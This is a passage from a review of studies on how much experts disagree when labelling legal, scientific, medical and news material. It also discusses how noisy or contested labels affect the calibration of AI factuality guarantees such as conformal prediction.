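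Applicants allege violations of 1.6 Convention articles per case on average, and the judges vote on each article separately, which gives 17,604 case-article pairs. The judges split on 1,207 of them (7%), and about 60% of the split Chamber votes had a single dissenter. Even if every split had been four to three, two judges picked at random from the same Chamber would have agreed 96% of the time, and a system that predicted every majority would have matched a random judge 97% of the time.

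Lawyers in general probably disagree much more than this. The judges deliberate before they vote, so their votes record only the disagreement that remains. Discussion can resolve a lot of disagreement, as it did among the three specialists in the breast biopsy study. The data set also covers only ten prominent articles of the Convention, and many of the court's cases are routine, so the judges' task is easier than that of a lawyer who advises alone on a novel question.

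Xu and colleagues sort the possible causes of a split into features of the case and differences among the judges. The law may support more than one reading, which is common under the Convention because its drafters worded it flexibly so that countries could adapt it. A long file may present the facts inconsistently, or the case may raise a social or political issue without clear precedent. The judges come from 46 countries, have different legal training and rank values differently, and both their views and the case law change over time. Earlier legal research found that the judge from the accused country dissents more often than the others when the court finds a violation. Careless mistakes could also cause a split, but Xu and colleagues expect few in a court's votes.

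To test some of these causes, the researchers used entropy to compare how evenly judges split across types of case. Entropy is 0 for a unanimous vote and 0.69 for an even split. For a Chamber, it is 0.41 when one judge dissents and 0.60 when two do. Average entropy was slightly higher for cases against western European, Nordic or Mediterranean states (0.51) than for cases against other states (0.48). Earlier scholars thought the court treats the first group with more deference. Entropy was also higher when the applicant was vulnerable (0.62 against 0.50). The researchers expected the court's "key cases" to have higher entropy because they often raise novel legal questions, but it was slightly lower than in other cases. Legal experts suggested that the court chooses its key cases after they are decided and prefers those on which the judges agreed.

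Xu and colleagues conclude that the context of a case divides judges more than uncertainty about the law does, but their evidence is thin. Averages near 0.5 are possible only if unanimous votes were left out, so the tests compare how evenly judges split once they disagree and don't show what makes them disagree. The result for vulnerable applicants may also be due to chance, because the paper gives its p-value as 0.006, but the test statistic beside it, −1.89, corresponds to about 0.06.

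The researchers also used LegalBERT, a small language model trained on legal text, to predict from the facts of a case whether the court would find a violation. Its F1 score was 69% where the judges were unanimous and 54% where they split. On split votes, its predicted probability of a violation differed from the share of judges who found one by an average of 41 percentage points. A model that always predicted 50% would be off by at most 36 points on a split Chamber vote.

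Training the model on vote shares instead of majority verdicts reduced the average gap only slightly, from 41.0 to 40.7 points. Temperature scaling, a standard correction for overconfidence, reduced it to 28 points, but only by pushing nearly all predictions towards 50%. It increased the gap on unanimous votes from 25 to 37 points.

Models much newer and larger than LegalBERT also have trouble predicting dissent. In *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (2026), Zheng, Lee and colleagues gave ten language models 110 US Supreme Court cases, each with one majority opinion and one dissent. Given only the facts and the legal question, the models chose the majority's answer 91% of the time, perhaps because their training data included many of the decisions. The researchers then added a profile of one unnamed judge's legal philosophy, built from that judge's earlier opinions, and asked how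 the judge would answer. The models were right for 83% of the judges who wrote the majority opinion but only 41% of those who wrote the dissent. Such models could do well on voted coverage while poorly representing the distribution of judges' opinions.

### Why agreement among lawyers varies so much

When lawyers and law students label material for AI research, their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, ranges from 0.10 to 0.87. Much of this variation seems to depend on how much the task leaves to their own judgement.

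The figure of 0.87 comes from *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics* (Lee, On and colleagues, 2025). Two groups of licensed Korean lawyers graded AI predictions of how courts would decide 44 cases. For each case, the lawyers had a list of the issues in the court's written judgment. In a dispute over life insurance, for example, one issue might be whether the death had an external cause. The lawyers checked whether the AI had mentioned each issue and reached the same conclusion as the court, so they never had to decide a case themselves. Half of the total score depended on whether the AI had predicted the court's final order, which left the lawyers little room to disagree.

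Questions about contracts require more interpretation. In *LeMAJ (Legal LLM-as-a-Judge)*, Enguehard, Van Ermengem and colleagues (2025) had two legal experts grade 150 AI answers about contracts on a five-point scale. The experts gave the same grade for correctness 77% of the time. When software first divided each answer into single claims and the experts judged those, agreement rose to 88%. Chance could account for much of this agreement, because over 90% of the answers were fully correct.

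Splitting answers into claims raised agreement on relevance only from 53% to 54%. A lawyer can check a claim about payment terms against the contract, but whether the claim belongs in the answer depends on what the client wants to know. Conformal factuality also splits answers into claims, and this result suggests that the split helps experts agree about facts but not about what an answer should include.

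Regulations often state a standard without saying exactly what meets it. Article 15 of the EU's AI Act, for example, requires high-risk AI systems to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy. *AIReg-Bench* (Marino, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) had people with legal training judge compliance with the Act. A language model wrote 120 extracts from the technical documents of fictional systems, some with deliberate breaches. Three raters from a group of six law students, law graduates and qualified lawyers scored each extract from 1 (very unlikely to comply) to 5 (very likely). Their agreement, measured by alpha, was 0.651. Article 15 was one of the two articles on which they disagreed most. In the most extreme case, one expert gave a credit-scoring system a 1 and the other two gave it a 5.

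Some of this disagreement came from differences in strictness. One expert scored about 0.9 points lower on average than the others, and another scored 0.6 points higher. Without these two, alpha would have been 0.786. Marino and colleagues kept them in, because removing people after seeing their answers would make agreement look better than it was. For anyone issuing a guarantee, differences in strictness are a bigger problem than random slips, because slips by different experts partly cancel out. A strict expert who labels a large share of the calibration set raises the threshold that every future answer must meet.

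Interpreting a judge's philosophy is harder still. In the Supreme Court study, three annotators with legal training read 220 opinions and answered 14 questions about each, such as whether it leaned towards natural law (the view that law depends on moral principles) or legal positivism (the view that it depends on what institutions have laid down). They could also answer "unknown". Pairs of annotators agreed on 69% of labels, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.474. Zheng and colleagues considered the task partly subjective, so they published all three annotators' labels without merging them. Every case had a dissent, which made the material more contentious than a random sample of judgments.

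*JUDGEBERT* (Beauchemin, Albert-Rochette and colleagues, 2025) reports the lowest agreement, in a study of plain-language versions of Quebec insurance contracts. In Quebec law a bicycle is a "vehicle" but not an "automobile", so swapping the two words in a simplification may change who is covered. GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, simplified 297 passages, and five law students scored each version from 1 to 10 for how well it kept the legal meaning. They gave the same score only 26% of the time, and alpha was 0.10.

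The scoring method magnified small differences. Each student first decided whether a simplification was accurate (7 to 10), imprecise (2 to 6) or clearly wrong (1), and then took one point off the top of that range for each error. Two students who found the same single error could give it scores of 9 and 5. The students also saw each passage without the rest of the contract and had to guess what the missing clauses said. Three of them were fairly lenient and often gave a 10, while the other two gave a 1 more often. Beauchemin and colleagues suggest that knowledge of the likely context and case law may explain the split. They used the average of the five scores as the final label, so some passages may have a label that none of the students would agree with.

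The same five students reached an alpha of 0.55 when they sorted the passages into 18 types of clause, such as exclusions, so poor legal knowledge can't fully explain the 0.10. The two contract experts also agreed far more often about the correctness of the same answers than about their relevance. Comparisons within one group of raters are better evidence than comparisons between studies, where the raters' qualifications, the material and the statistics all differ.

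### Faulty questions in physics and bioengineering

Researchers test AI models on scientific benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions that usually come with an answer key written by experts. When a model's answer differs from the key, the key may be wrong. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) asked physicists to check six such benchmarks.

One was the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, a large collection of difficult questions that experts wrote for testing AI. Of its 230 questions, 202 can be answered without an image. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol had up to five attempts at each of the 202 and failed 98, according to the original grading. The physicists found that 86 of those 98 had a faulty question or answer key. In another four, the grader had rejected a correct answer, and the model was wrong on only eight. At least 43% of the 202 questions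 were therefore faulty, and the true share may be higher because nobody checked the 104 that the model passed.

Specialists checked all 50 questions in a benchmark on condensed matter theory, which deals with solids and liquids, and found faults in 30. They repaired 29 and dropped one. GPT-5.6-Sol's average score then rose from 61% to 87%. A factuality filter calibrated on the original answer key would have treated many correct answers as errors and so deleted more than it needed to.

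Some of the faults were plain mistakes. One answer key gave −√2 as the ratio of two quantities that can't be negative, although its own algebra led to 2 − √2. Other questions left out information the answer depended on. One, about the energy of a magnetic system, didn't specify which of two common spin conventions it used, and the resulting energies differ by a factor of four. Two physicists could give different answers and both be right. The reviewer added the missing formula, which left only one correct answer.

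A third question was whether a particle on a spring could ever return to its resting position faster than it does under critical damping, the amount of friction that stops it soonest without overshooting. The answer in the key was no. The reviewer pointed out that with less friction the particle can reach that position sooner, although it then overshoots. Whoever wrote the question may have been thinking of the time the particle takes to settle.

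The reviewers didn't always agree on what had gone wrong. For four of the benchmarks, physics PhD students examined 250 answers that the original graders had rejected, and two students independently examined 196 of them. The two agreed in 71% of cases on whether to blame the benchmark, the grader or the model. In most of the 56 disagreements, one student blamed the benchmark and the other blamed the grader, so neither blamed the model. In 22, only one student blamed the model. After a third review settled the disagreements, 12 of the 250 answers counted as model errors, so that review must have overruled at least ten of the 22 verdicts against the model. As with the clinicians who checked hospital summaries, reviewers agreed least often on answers that one of them considered wrong. All the reviewers had seen a preliminary review written by an AI system, which may have made them agree more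 often.

Biology has similar problems. For *BioEVAL* (2026), Ye, Suja and colleagues tested 21 AI models on 380 multiple-choice questions collected from research groups in bioengineering. They then asked experts from other groups to review a mix of the 20 questions that the fewest models had answered correctly and 20 that every model had answered correctly, without telling them which were which. The experts recommended changing or removing 16 of the hard questions and five of the easy ones. They often objected to ambiguous wording, phrases such as "least important", or questions with more than one defensible answer.

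The experts were divided about the hard questions. Of their 109 votes on these, 36% favored leaving the question as it was, compared with 78% of the 122 votes on the easy questions. When a question has two defensible answers, scientists may really disagree, or the question may just need better wording.

All of these benchmarks ask for one definite answer and are meant to exclude unsettled questions. Their error rates show how often a supposedly settled question has a faulty answer key. We can learn little from them about how far scientists disagree on open questions, where a reviewer couldn't fix the key by adding a missing assumption.

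### When individual chemists disagree but their majority does not

Even when the answer key is sound, experts may often disagree with it. *ChemExplain* (Chen, Baker and colleagues, 2026) built multiple-choice questions from published chemistry papers. Each question shows a molecule or reaction, describes an effect, and asks which of four features best explains it. The keyed answer is the source paper's explanation. Eight chemists, five of them faculty members, answered 600 of the questions before seeing that explanation.

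At least five of the eight chemists chose the answer in the key on 94% of questions, and it was the most popular option on 99.7%. But all eight chose it on only 8.3%, and the average chemist got 73.3% right.

| Chemists who chose the keyed answer | Questions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All 8 | 50 | 8.3% |
| 7 | 100 | 16.7% |
| 6 | 210 | 35.0% |
| 5 | 204 | 34.0% |
| 4 or fewer | 36 | 6.0% |

These counts imply that two chemists picked at random gave the same answer a little over half the time. A system that always gave the keyed answer would have a voted coverage of almost 100% but an aggregated coverage of about 73%.

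Gaps in individual chemists' knowledge probably explain most of the disagreement. One faculty member, a specialist in organic and medicinal chemistry, scored 94.1% on questions within his field and 42.3% on the rest. On the 414 questions where two or three chemists missed the keyed answer, they chose different wrong options 78% of the time. If many chemists had believed a rival explanation, more of them would have chosen the same wrong option.

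A quality check had already removed questions with ambiguous answers, so the high majority support is partly a result of selection. The results also show that "expert" is too broad a description of a labeller. A chemist working outside his field added mostly noise to the labels, and a panel drawn from a whole discipline will often include several people working outside theirs.

### Checking news claims

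With news, the facts may also change after an AI system answers and before someone checks the answer. In *NewsBench* (2026), Wilde, Fisher and colleagues asked specialists with fact-checking experience to label claims from AI answers about politics and current events as true or false. The specialists could search for evidence and knew when the AI had written each answer. Their agreement, measured by alpha, was 0.47 on about 200 claims that the team used to develop its method and 0.39 on about 300 new ones.

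The team had chosen the new claims so that about a fifth would be false. If the specialists also marked about a fifth as false, an alpha of 0.39 means they agreed on roughly 80% of claims. But when one of them marked a claim as false, another would have done the same only about half the time.

The specialists' explanations of their labels showed that most disagreements were about how strictly to apply the standard. The specialists usually agreed on the underlying facts. For example, one claim was that "most states" openly say the UN Security Council's structure has a serious legitimacy deficit. Two people could read the same government statements and still disagree on whether they add up to "most states".

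The specialists had instructions to mark a claim as false only if clear evidence contradicted it, and as true otherwise, even if it was ambiguous or open to legitimate disagreement. A guarantee calibrated on these labels would therefore mean that an answer contains no clearly refuted claims, which may well be less than a reader expects on seeing "90% factual".

The specialists also differed in strictness from the AI judge that Wilde and colleagues trained to imitate them. Senior fact-checkers reviewed more than 200 claims that the judge had marked as false and the specialists as true. For 60% of these claims, they found that either the judge was right or the claim was ambiguous. One such claim was that "all restrictions" on Iran's missile program had expired, when some were still in force.

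The specialists agreed more on matters that might seem subjective. Alpha was 0.72 for whether an answer was politically neutral, and 0.65 for whether a biased answer leaned left or right. They judged neutrality using a flowchart with separate rules for different kinds of question. Alpha for the type of source an answer cited, such as scholarly or journalistic, rose from 0.74 to 0.82 after the team refined its guidelines, and was 0.83 on new material. Detailed rules can therefore produce high agreement even on a contested concept, though people who reject the rules may not accept the labels. Wilde and colleagues accept that reasonable people could draw the lines elsewhere.

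Small differences in a judge's strictness can greatly change how many answers pass. When the team used its AI judge to test Claude Opus 4.7, an Anthropic model, the judge marked only 4.3% of claims as false, but the average answer contained 17 claims, and 41% of answers had at least one such false claim. A more lenient judge that accepted a few of the borderline claims could have passed many more answers.

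### Results by field

The table lists the main results. The statistics measure different things, so a higher value in one row doesn't always mean closer agreement than a lower value in another.

| Task | Raters | Statistic | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Law** | | | |
| Deciding whether a state violated a Convention article | Benches of 3, 7 or 17 judges, after deliberation | Unanimous votes | 93% |
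| Grading AI predictions against a court's judgment | Two groups of Korean lawyers | Krippendorff's alpha | 0.87 |
| Judging whether answers about contracts are correct | Two legal experts | Percent agreement | 77% (whole answers), 88% (split into claims) |
| Judging whether answers about contracts are relevant | Two legal experts | Percent agreement | 53% (whole answers), 54% (split into claims) |
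| Rating compliance with the EU AI Act | Three per extract, from six law students, graduates and lawyers | Krippendorff's alpha | 0.651 |
| Identifying legal philosophy in court opinions | Three annotators with legal training | Fleiss' kappa | 0.474 |
| Judging whether simplified clauses keep their legal meaning | Five law students | Krippendorff's alpha | 0.10 |
| **Science** | | | |
| Explaining chemical effects | Eight chemists | Questions on which at least five chose the keyed answer | 94% |
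| Explaining chemical effects | Eight chemists | Average accuracy against the key | 73.3% |
| Deciding why a grader rejected a physics answer | Two physics PhD students per answer | Percent agreement | 71% |
| Reviewing bioengineering questions | Experts from 17 research groups | Votes to leave the question unchanged | 36% (hardest), 78% (easiest) |
| **Current affairs** | | | |
| Checking whether news claims are true | At least two specialists per claim | Krippendorff's alpha | 0.39 |
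| Judging whether answers are politically neutral | At least two specialists per answer | Krippendorff's alpha | 0.72 |
| Classifying the type of source cited | At least two specialists per source | Krippendorff's alpha | 0.83 |

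## Telling labelling errors from real disputes

Agreement statistics measure how often experts disagree but not why, which anyone calibrating a factuality guarantee needs to know. The calibration should ignore a label if a doctor rejected a true claim by clicking the wrong button. But if the doctor had a sound reason that colleagues overlooked or weighed differently, ignoring the label makes the guarantee cover less than its users think.

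### Four kinds of disagreement

Some disagreements between annotators are just labelling errors. In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) asked four annotators to judge whether one sentence follows from another and to explain each label. One passage said that some people made little effort to convert the inhabitants of Asia to Christianity, despite the Jesuit presence there. An annotator marked it as implying that the Jesuits had helped to convert the inhabitants, and gave an explanation that seems to belong to a different item. At least a month later, the same annotator rejected that label.

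Other disagreements arise because the claim is unclear. The five doctors who split over the shingles claim had different patients in mind and may agree on the medical facts. If the claim specified the patient, all five might well give the same answer.

Sometimes the question is clear and has an answer, but the evidence doesn't settle it. Bones and organs overlap on a chest X-ray and can hide a nodule that a CT scan would show. If two radiologists disagree about whether a faint shadow is a nodule, one of them is wrong, even if nobody could tell which from the X-ray. In *Default-threshold operating-point validation of a commercial chest radiograph AI system*, radiologists used CT scans to establish whether an abnormality was there, then separately recorded whether a reader could reasonably have identified it on the X-ray.

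A question may also have no single answer because it depends on values or on an open legal standard. Two lawyers could know every relevant fact about a credit-scoring system and still disagree about whether its accuracy is "appropriate", as the EU's AI Act requires, because they must decide for themselves how many errors are acceptable.

Slips need correcting and unclear claims need rewriting, ideally before calibration starts. When the evidence is inconclusive, better evidence would help, and without it the labels are noisy estimates of one correct answer that is still unknown. An open question has no such answer to estimate, so whoever issues a guarantee has to specify whose judgement it is based on or make it cover a range of judgements. Real disputes can combine all of these problems, as when a hurried doctor misreads a vague claim about an unproven drug.

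### Disagreement, facts and majorities

A question can have a factual answer even when people persistently disagree about it, as with the nodule. Kucharski's *When is the 'ground truth' not quite the whole truth?* gives another example, a livestock competition in which people's guesses of an ox's weight differed, but the ox still weighed 1,198 lb. Kucharski contrasts this with labelling the emotions in a text, where two votes for "approval" don't make a third reader's "gratitude" wrong. The cases differ in whether anything other than opinion could settle the question, which can't be inferred from how much people disagree.

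The ox example can also lead to the opposite mistake of assuming that if there is a fact, the majority has found it. The average guess was 1,197 lb, but we know how good that was only because someone weighed the ox. Majority votes improve on individual judgement when voters err independently and are each more likely to be right than wrong. If each radiologist independently has only a 40% chance of noticing a particular nodule, a majority of a panel of five will notice it 32% of the time, and a majority of a panel of 101 only about 2%.

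Experts can also share a bias. In *Truth Is a Lie* (Aroyo and Welty, 2015), medical experts and untrained online workers labelled the relation that a sentence expressed between two medical terms. One sentence was about the first physician to identify the relationship between hemophilia and hemophilic arthropathy, a joint disease. The experts knew that hemophilia causes the disease and marked the sentence as expressing that relation, but the sentence doesn't specify the relationship. The online workers read it more literally. Conformal factuality is open to the same error, because its annotators judge whether a reference supports a claim, and a doctor who already knows the claim is true may not check the reference.

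### One truth or several

On the traditional view, annotators are imperfect instruments that measure something real. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, write this as

label = μⱼ + βⱼ + ρᵢ + σᵢⱼₜ,

where μⱼ is the true label of item j and the other terms are errors. The difficulty of the item contributes βⱼ, the annotator's consistent tendencies, such as strictness, contribute ρᵢ, and passing influences such as tiredness contribute σᵢⱼₜ. (For yes-or-no labels, the sum determines the probability of a correct label.) The model's appeal is that it can explain a lot of disagreement without giving up on a single truth, since hard items and careless or strict annotators are enough to produce it. To allow for several truths, Chew and colleagues add a term δᵢⱼ to μⱼ, which stands for a stable difference in how annotator i interprets item j.

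Aroyo and Welty reject the idea of a single truth. They claim that "outside mathematics, truth is entirely relative" and closely tied to agreement. One of their main examples is a sentence about patients with severe kidney failure who received gadolinium agents and showed signs of the disease nephrogenic systemic fibrosis. Annotators disagreed on whether the sentence expressed a "cause" or a "side effect". By the official definitions, a cause is sufficient to produce its effect, while a side effect is only a possible result of a drug. Most experts could not tell which the sentence expressed, so Aroyo and Welty conclude that its correct interpretation is a matter of opinion.

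That is convincing about the sentence, but it doesn't support Aroyo and Welty's claim about truth in general. Whether gadolinium agents can cause the disease is a medical question that evidence can answer. Aroyo and Welty also don't accept every label as valid, since they exclude workers who regularly disagree with the crowd and don't agree with anyone else in particular. They report that this and a related measure identify low-quality workers with more than 90% effectiveness, but the rule could also exclude a lone specialist who was right.

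Aroyo and Welty's practical warnings hold up better. Under one set of guidelines, annotators had to treat geographic relations as static, so a sentence saying that Monica Lewinsky went somewhere to get away from Washington counted as placing her in Washington. Rules like this raise agreement by deciding the answer in advance. Aroyo and Welty also found that the spread of answers stabilised only with about 15 annotators per sentence, three times as many as labelled each X-ray in the CheXpert data.

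In *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, Plank (2022) defines human label variation as plausible differences between annotators' labels, excluding errors such as attention slips. She prefers "variation" to "disagreement" because "disagreement" implies that two views can't both hold. She writes that assuming a single truth makes sense when people largely agree, as on whether a picture contains a bird, but often doesn't for questions such as whether a comment is toxic. Agreement is a poor guide to which questions have one answer, though, since radiologists can disagree about whether a nodule is present, even though it either is or isn't. Plank acknowledges that the field still needs a theory of what separates an error from a hard case.

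Kapania, Posada and colleagues (2026), who reviewed research on data annotation, call it a fallacy to treat human disagreement as technical noise. But "noise" accurately describes slips. Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff (2026), in *Position*, argue that people construct every ground truth, even one based on measuring instruments, by choosing the sources, the categories and the labellers. One of their examples is a widely used mushroom data set with labels from a field guide. The data set's compiler labelled mushrooms of "unknown edibility" as poisonous and didn't record which ones they were.

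The mushroom example shows that a label can depend on a convention, but it doesn't show that edibility does, because eating the mushroom would have the same effects whatever its label. The convention is also less cautious than it looks, because when nobody knows whether a mushroom is edible, a filter calibrated on these labels would treat "this mushroom is edible" as an error but accept "this mushroom is poisonous" as correct.

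### What a court's majority settles

In law, a vote can create a fact. If four judges at the European Court of Human Rights find a violation and three do not, even a lawyer who sides with the dissenters should accept that the court found a violation. The lawyer can still dispute whether the Convention required that result. The majority may have misread the text or earlier cases, and a later court may depart from its reasoning. Xu and colleagues describe how judges interpret existing case law to decide a case, and how their decision then becomes part of the basis for later ones. A badly reasoned judgment can therefore become an accurate guide to how courts will rule.

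Xu and colleagues also distinguish uncertainty about the law from uncertainty about the facts. In a trial over a road accident, the evidence may not settle whether the driver passed a red light, a question of fact. Whether the driver took "reasonable care" depends on an open legal standard. The verdict settles both questions for the parties, but whether the light was red doesn't depend on the verdict.

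Legal philosophers disagree about whether an open standard has a correct application before any court rules on it. Someone issuing a guarantee can often avoid this question by attributing the claim to an authority. "The court held, by four votes to three, that the state violated Article 8" is either true or false, and anyone can check which. "The national guideline recommends this drug" is likewise easier to label than "this drug is the best choice". But the reader then learns only what the authority decided, not whether it was right.

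### Physicians' disagreements in HealthBench

Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, studied why doctors disagree about AI answers. They used labels from HealthBench, an OpenAI benchmark for medical AI, in which 186 physicians made 60,896 yes-or-no judgements on 29,511 cases. For each case, physicians read a conversation and an AI response and decided whether the response met one of 34 criteria, on matters such as emergency referrals and hedging. Physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases. Because they answered "yes" 77% of the time, this corresponds to a Krippendorff's alpha of a little under 0.4.

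The researchers first split the variance in the labels by source. The physician accounted for 2.4% and the criterion for 15.8%, and the remaining 81.8% was at the level of the individual case. Physicians therefore differed little in overall strictness, unlike the raters of AI Act compliance. Removing the votes of seven outlying physicians lowered the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points.

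The 81.8% of variance includes both disagreement about the same case and differences between responses that plainly meet a criterion and responses that plainly don't. Disagreement about the same case makes up only about 60% of the total variance, given how often two physicians disagreed and how often they said "yes".

Borgohain and Mariathas found that the criterion explained only 3.6% to 6.9% of the disagreement between physicians. No two of the 26 medical specialties differed reliably, and models that used the full text of each case predicted disagreement no better than chance. Physicians disagreed most about responses of middling quality, but this is partly a result of the method, because the study used the same votes to measure quality.

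The most useful clue came from 8,526 cases for which physicians, in a separate exercise, had classified the uncertainty in the conversation. They called it reducible if it came from missing context or ambiguous phrasing, and irreducible if the medical question was itself unsettled.

| Uncertainty in the conversation | Cases | Physicians disagreed | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% | 1 (baseline) |
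| Irreducible only | 2,376 | 13.4% | 1.01 (0.82–1.25) |
| Some reducible | 3,420 | 28.0% | 2.55 (2.13–3.06) |

Reducible uncertainty multiplied the odds of disagreement by 2.55, while irreducible uncertainty had no detectable effect. This supports rewriting unclear questions before collecting labels. However, the tags explained only 3.4% of the variation in disagreement, and nobody supplied the missing context and asked the physicians again, so the benefit is untested.

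The result also doesn't show that doctors agree on unsettled medical questions. They judged whether responses met criteria, not whether medical claims were true. Two doctors who know that the evidence for a drug is inconclusive can easily agree that an answer should include that caveat. But they might well disagree if they had to label "this drug works" as true or false.

Most cases (94.1%) had exactly two graders. When two graders disagree, the tie doesn't show which answer most physicians would give, or whether the profession is split evenly or nine to one. Even if only one physician in ten dissents, two physicians will disagree 18% of the time, and the case will look contested. Agreement is also weak evidence that a question is settled, because two physicians will agree half the time when the profession is evenly divided.

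### Asking the same expert again

No HealthBench physician judged the same case twice, so the study can't separate slips from stable differences of opinion. Borgohain and Mariathas suggest that inconsistency within each physician could account for 20% to 40% of the case-level variance. They base this on a study by Jackson and colleagues, in which pathologists who read the same atypia slide twice agreed with themselves only 53% of the time. In a study by Elmore and colleagues, pathologists matched a specialist panel on 48% of atypia readings. Much of the disagreement between pathologists may therefore come from each pathologist's own inconsistency.

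Asking annotators the same question again can also reveal mistakes in text labels. The four annotators in *VariErr NLI* rejected 11% of their own 1,933 explanations when shown them again. Removing these raised agreement (alpha) from 0.35 to 0.50, which still left plenty of disagreement. Removing the explanations that most of the other annotators rejected raised alpha to 0.69, but some increase was inevitable because this filter selects for agreement.

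These annotators were linguistics students and one of the researchers, and they labelled items on which earlier annotators had disagreed, so the 11% may not carry over to doctors or lawyers. They also saw each other's explanations the second time, so they may have changed their minds rather than noticed a mistake. In one case, an annotator withdrew a label that two of the other three accepted. A cleaner test would ask annotators the same question again without showing them anyone else's answer.

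An expert who gives the same answer twice may be wrong both times, for example by applying an outdated rule. Chew and colleagues therefore searched the same data for pairs of annotators who consistently accepted each other's reasoning, which could mean that they shared a coherent interpretation. In their model, the variance was 0.23 for particular pairs, 0.94 for items and 1.16 for the person judging. They conclude that individual truths describe the task better than a single truth. The figures look more mixed, because the variance for items was about four times that for pairs, and the differences between judges may only reflect how strict each judge was. Chew and colleagues accept that even a strong pattern of like-minded pairs would not prove that there are several truths, since specialists might form one group and novices the other.

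### Adding context and discussing cases

Discussion can reveal that experts disagreed because they saw the same data displayed differently. In *Expert Disagreement in Sequential Labeling*, Schaekermann, Law and colleagues recorded three sleep technologists discussing 30 disputed segments of overnight recordings. The technologists had to assign each 30-second segment to one of five sleep stages. The two most common causes of disagreement were that they had scaled the signals differently on their screens and that some segments contained more than one stage, so they disagreed about which was dominant. Matching the display settings can resolve the first problem, but the second comes partly from having to choose one label.

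The technologists agreed unanimously on all 30 segments, although they could have declared any of them irresolvable. But their decisions matched their earlier majority votes only moderately (a kappa of 0.54), and matched one technologist's original labels hardly better than chance (0.02). The majority may often have been wrong, or the most persuasive people may have prevailed.

In trial meetings for *Understanding Expert Disagreement in Medical Data Analysis through Structured Adjudication* (Schaekermann, Beaton and colleagues, 2019), dominant participants and those who seemed most expert sometimes biased the discussion. For the main study, the researchers put 36 sleep experts into panels of three and hid their identities. The experts took turns reviewing disputed segments online and had to support each decision with a rule from the scoring guidelines. The panels had initially disagreed on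 4,543 of 10,349 segments (44%), and 37% of those disputes remained unresolved after all three rounds.

The two studies used different experts and recordings, so the format may not explain why one group resolved every disagreement and the other panels did not. Still, unanimity after a meeting is weaker evidence than it looks. A dispute that survives discussion may not be an open question either, because the recording may be too unclear to settle it.

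### Adjudication

Many projects send disputes to an adjudicator, often a senior colleague. A different adjudicator might have ruled the other way, which is why Elangovan and colleagues count the ruling as only one more opinion. Suppose 60% of experts favor one answer for an item, and the first two experts to label the item disagree. Their votes cancel out, and an adjudicator from the same population will choose the more popular answer 60% of the time. The final label on a disputed item is therefore no more reliable than one expert's opinion, even though three experts have given theirs.

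An adjudicator with better evidence can do more. The panel in *Evaluating artificial intelligence in the diagnosis of hip fractures* used follow-up X-rays, hospital records and, where available, CT and MRI scans, which can reveal a fracture that nobody could see on the first image. Such evidence is used less often in eye imaging. In the 167 data sets that *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device* covers, graders typically saw only the image that the AI saw. Some projects asked a senior clinician to settle disagreements, but this helps only if senior clinicians are more accurate on such images.

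One way to test adjudication is to have two panels label the same cases and compare their labels. In *Improving reference standards for validation of AI-based radiography* (2021), Duggan, Reicher and colleagues had two panels of three radiologists label the same 1,100 chest X-rays and resolve disagreements within each panel through online discussion. For all six findings, majority votes were more reproducible than individual labels, and discussion improved reproducibility further for some findings. If two panels agree, the label probably doesn't depend on who was on them. But both panels could still miss a nodule that doesn't show up on an X-ray.

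These checks are impossible if a project keeps only its final labels. In *Diagnostic Performance of ChatGPT-4o in Analyzing Oral Mucosal Lesions*, five clinicians had to reach a unanimous diagnosis for each of 110 images, but the researchers did not keep the individual ratings, so nobody can now tell which images were contested. Keeping each expert's first label as well takes almost no extra work and lets later users calibrate on the majority vote, the adjudicated label or the full spread of opinion.

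## Calibrating when one true answer exists but the labels are noisy

When a question has one true answer, such as whether a shadow on a chest X-ray is a nodule, a hospital that calibrates a system on radiologists' labels gets a guarantee about the labels, not the truth. Whether the guarantee also holds for the true answer depends mainly on how the labels err. Random mistakes usually make the threshold too strict, so the system is right more often than promised but lists more options, or deletes more claims, than it needs to. If raters all overlook the same kind of error, the threshold can be too lenient, and the hospital can't detect this from the calibration data.

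### Why random mistakes usually raise coverage

Einbinder, Bates and colleagues tested this in *Conformal Prediction is Robust to Label Noise* (2022), using 10,000 small photographs, each labeled by about 50 people. They treated the majority vote as the truth and calibrated on a single annotator's label, which differed from the majority vote on about 5% of images. The resulting prediction sets contained the majority label about 93% of the time, above the 90% target, and were larger than sets calibrated on clean labels.

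A simple model explains the increase. Penso, Goldberger and Fetaya (2025), in *Conformal Prediction of Classifiers with Many Classes based on Noisy Labels*, suppose that with probability ε a label drawn at random from all k options replaces the correct one. For a given threshold, let C be the share of questions whose prediction set contains the true label, N the share whose set contains the recorded label, and R the share whose set would contain a random label. R is just the average set size divided by k. The recorded label is the true one with probability 1 − ε and a random one otherwise, so

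N = (1 − ε)C + εR, which rearranges to C − N = ε(N − R) / (1 − ε).

Calibration makes N about 90%, so true coverage is above 90% whenever R is below 90%. R is below 90% when the average set leaves out more than a tenth of the options, as any useful set does.

Noisy labels can make the sets much larger. Suppose ε is 20% and the sets already contain every true label. Then N is 0.8 + 0.2R, which reaches 0.9 only when R is 0.5. The sets have to include half of all the options to contain half of the random labels. When Penso and colleagues tested this on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, the average set grew from 17 categories with clean labels to 503 with noisy ones, and true coverage was 99.9%.

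Einbinder and colleagues prove that true coverage stays at or above the target under several sets of conditions. When labels are randomly replaced, this holds for one common score if the classifier only ranks the options in the right order. If the score is 1 minus the probability of the label, their proof requires that the classifier outputs the exact probabilities of the noisy labels and that the noise is limited. For numerical labels, such as the diameter of a tumour, they show that measurement errors that are symmetric around the true value tend to widen the prediction intervals, which also keeps coverage at or above the target. But they also prove that any kind of noise lowers coverage for at least one score.

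### When mistakes lower coverage

Coverage can also fall without a contrived score. In a simulation with ten categories, Einbinder and colleagues relabelled items from the rarest categories as the most common one. This changed only 5% of labels, but coverage fell below the target. They point out that medical labels may contain the same kind of error, because annotators who see few abnormal scans are likely to mark some of them as normal.

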